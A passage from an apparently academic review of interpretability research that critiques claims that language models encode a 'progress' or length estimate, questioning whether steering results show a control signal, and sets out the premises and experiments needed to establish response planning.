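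Eisenstadt and colleagues also steered models with their progress direction, and concluded that it acts as a control signal in the model's computation. With one prompt on GSM8K, steering reduced the smaller model's average answer from about 500 tokens to fewer than 350. On 420 competition problems with a 512-token limit, steering increased the number the larger model solved from 36 to 100.

Most of that gain came from finishing within the limit. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, steering raised the number of problems solved only from 278 to 284, while a prompt asking for concise reasoning raised it to 316. The smaller model solved 102 problems with steering and 112 without it.

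The conclusion about a control signal is also weaker than it looks, because they made the change after the last layer. All that remains at that point is the final scoring of the tokens. If θ is the progress direction and w_k is the output vector of token k, adding αθ changes that token's score by

α · (w_k · θ)

which, apart from any rescaling, is a fixed bonus or penalty for each token. One could achieve the same by editing the scores directly, for instance to make "Wait" less likely and "Final" more likely. This would shorten the reasoning, but it can't show that the model uses an estimate of its progress, since no later layer is left to use it.

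Llama has more layers after layer 24, and these could use an estimate changed there. But part of the change also passes directly to the output, where it could simply make the end-of-text token less likely. Measuring how strongly w aligns with that token's output vector would indicate how much this direct effect matters.

### From a readable estimate to a plan

Dong and colleagues call a model's ability to encode the length of its coming answer "response planning", and by their definition a successful probe is enough to establish it. The researchers of *How Much is Left?* have similar evidence but avoid the word "plan", because they haven't shown that the model consults the estimate. The disagreement is mostly about what the word should mean. In the ordinary sense, in which a plan guides what someone does, the argument needs several premises:

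1. The activations contain information about how long the answer will be.
2. This information amounts to an estimate of length, and is more than a mixture of things that go with length.
3. Changing the estimate changes when the model stops.
4. The model uses the estimate when nobody interferes.
5. The model adjusts what it writes to fit the estimate.

Several groups have found good evidence, across many models, that activations contain information about length. It is much less certain that they contain an estimate of the length itself. A probe could predict length fairly well by combining the difficulty of the question with the stage of the solution, even if the model never combines them. Probes transfer unevenly between datasets, as we would expect if they often rely on such combinations.

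Steering gives some support to the claim that changing the model's estimate of the remaining length changes when it stops. But steering along a direction also changes anything else that direction represents, so the effect could come from a change in style or a lower score for the end-of-text token.

No experiment has tested whether the model uses the estimate in ordinary writing. Dong and colleagues also leave this question open. *How Much is Left?* says that answering it would require patching or ablating the natural activity along the direction. A model could end an answer without such an estimate. For example, if it has added the last two numbers and stated the total, the end-of-text token is the likely next token because the task is complete. A probe could predict from the same activations that few tokens remain, but the low count would not be the reason the model stops.

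If ablating the direction made the model stop at the wrong time, the cause could be that the model no longer represented whether the task was complete. The experiment would be more convincing if the model still solved the problems and stated the results correctly, and only the length of its explanations changed.

A plan differs from a forecast most clearly in the last premise, that the model fits its writing to the estimate. Suppose the activations suggest a total of 200 tokens, and a researcher inserts a relevant 50-token aside after the first 100. If the model planned the total, it would write about 50 more tokens and leave something out. If it continues until it has said what the question requires, it would write about 100 more, and a good probe would still estimate about 100 remaining tokens after the aside. Repeating this test over many questions, with asides of different lengths, would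 show whether open answers have anything like the target length set by a request for a ten-word sentence.
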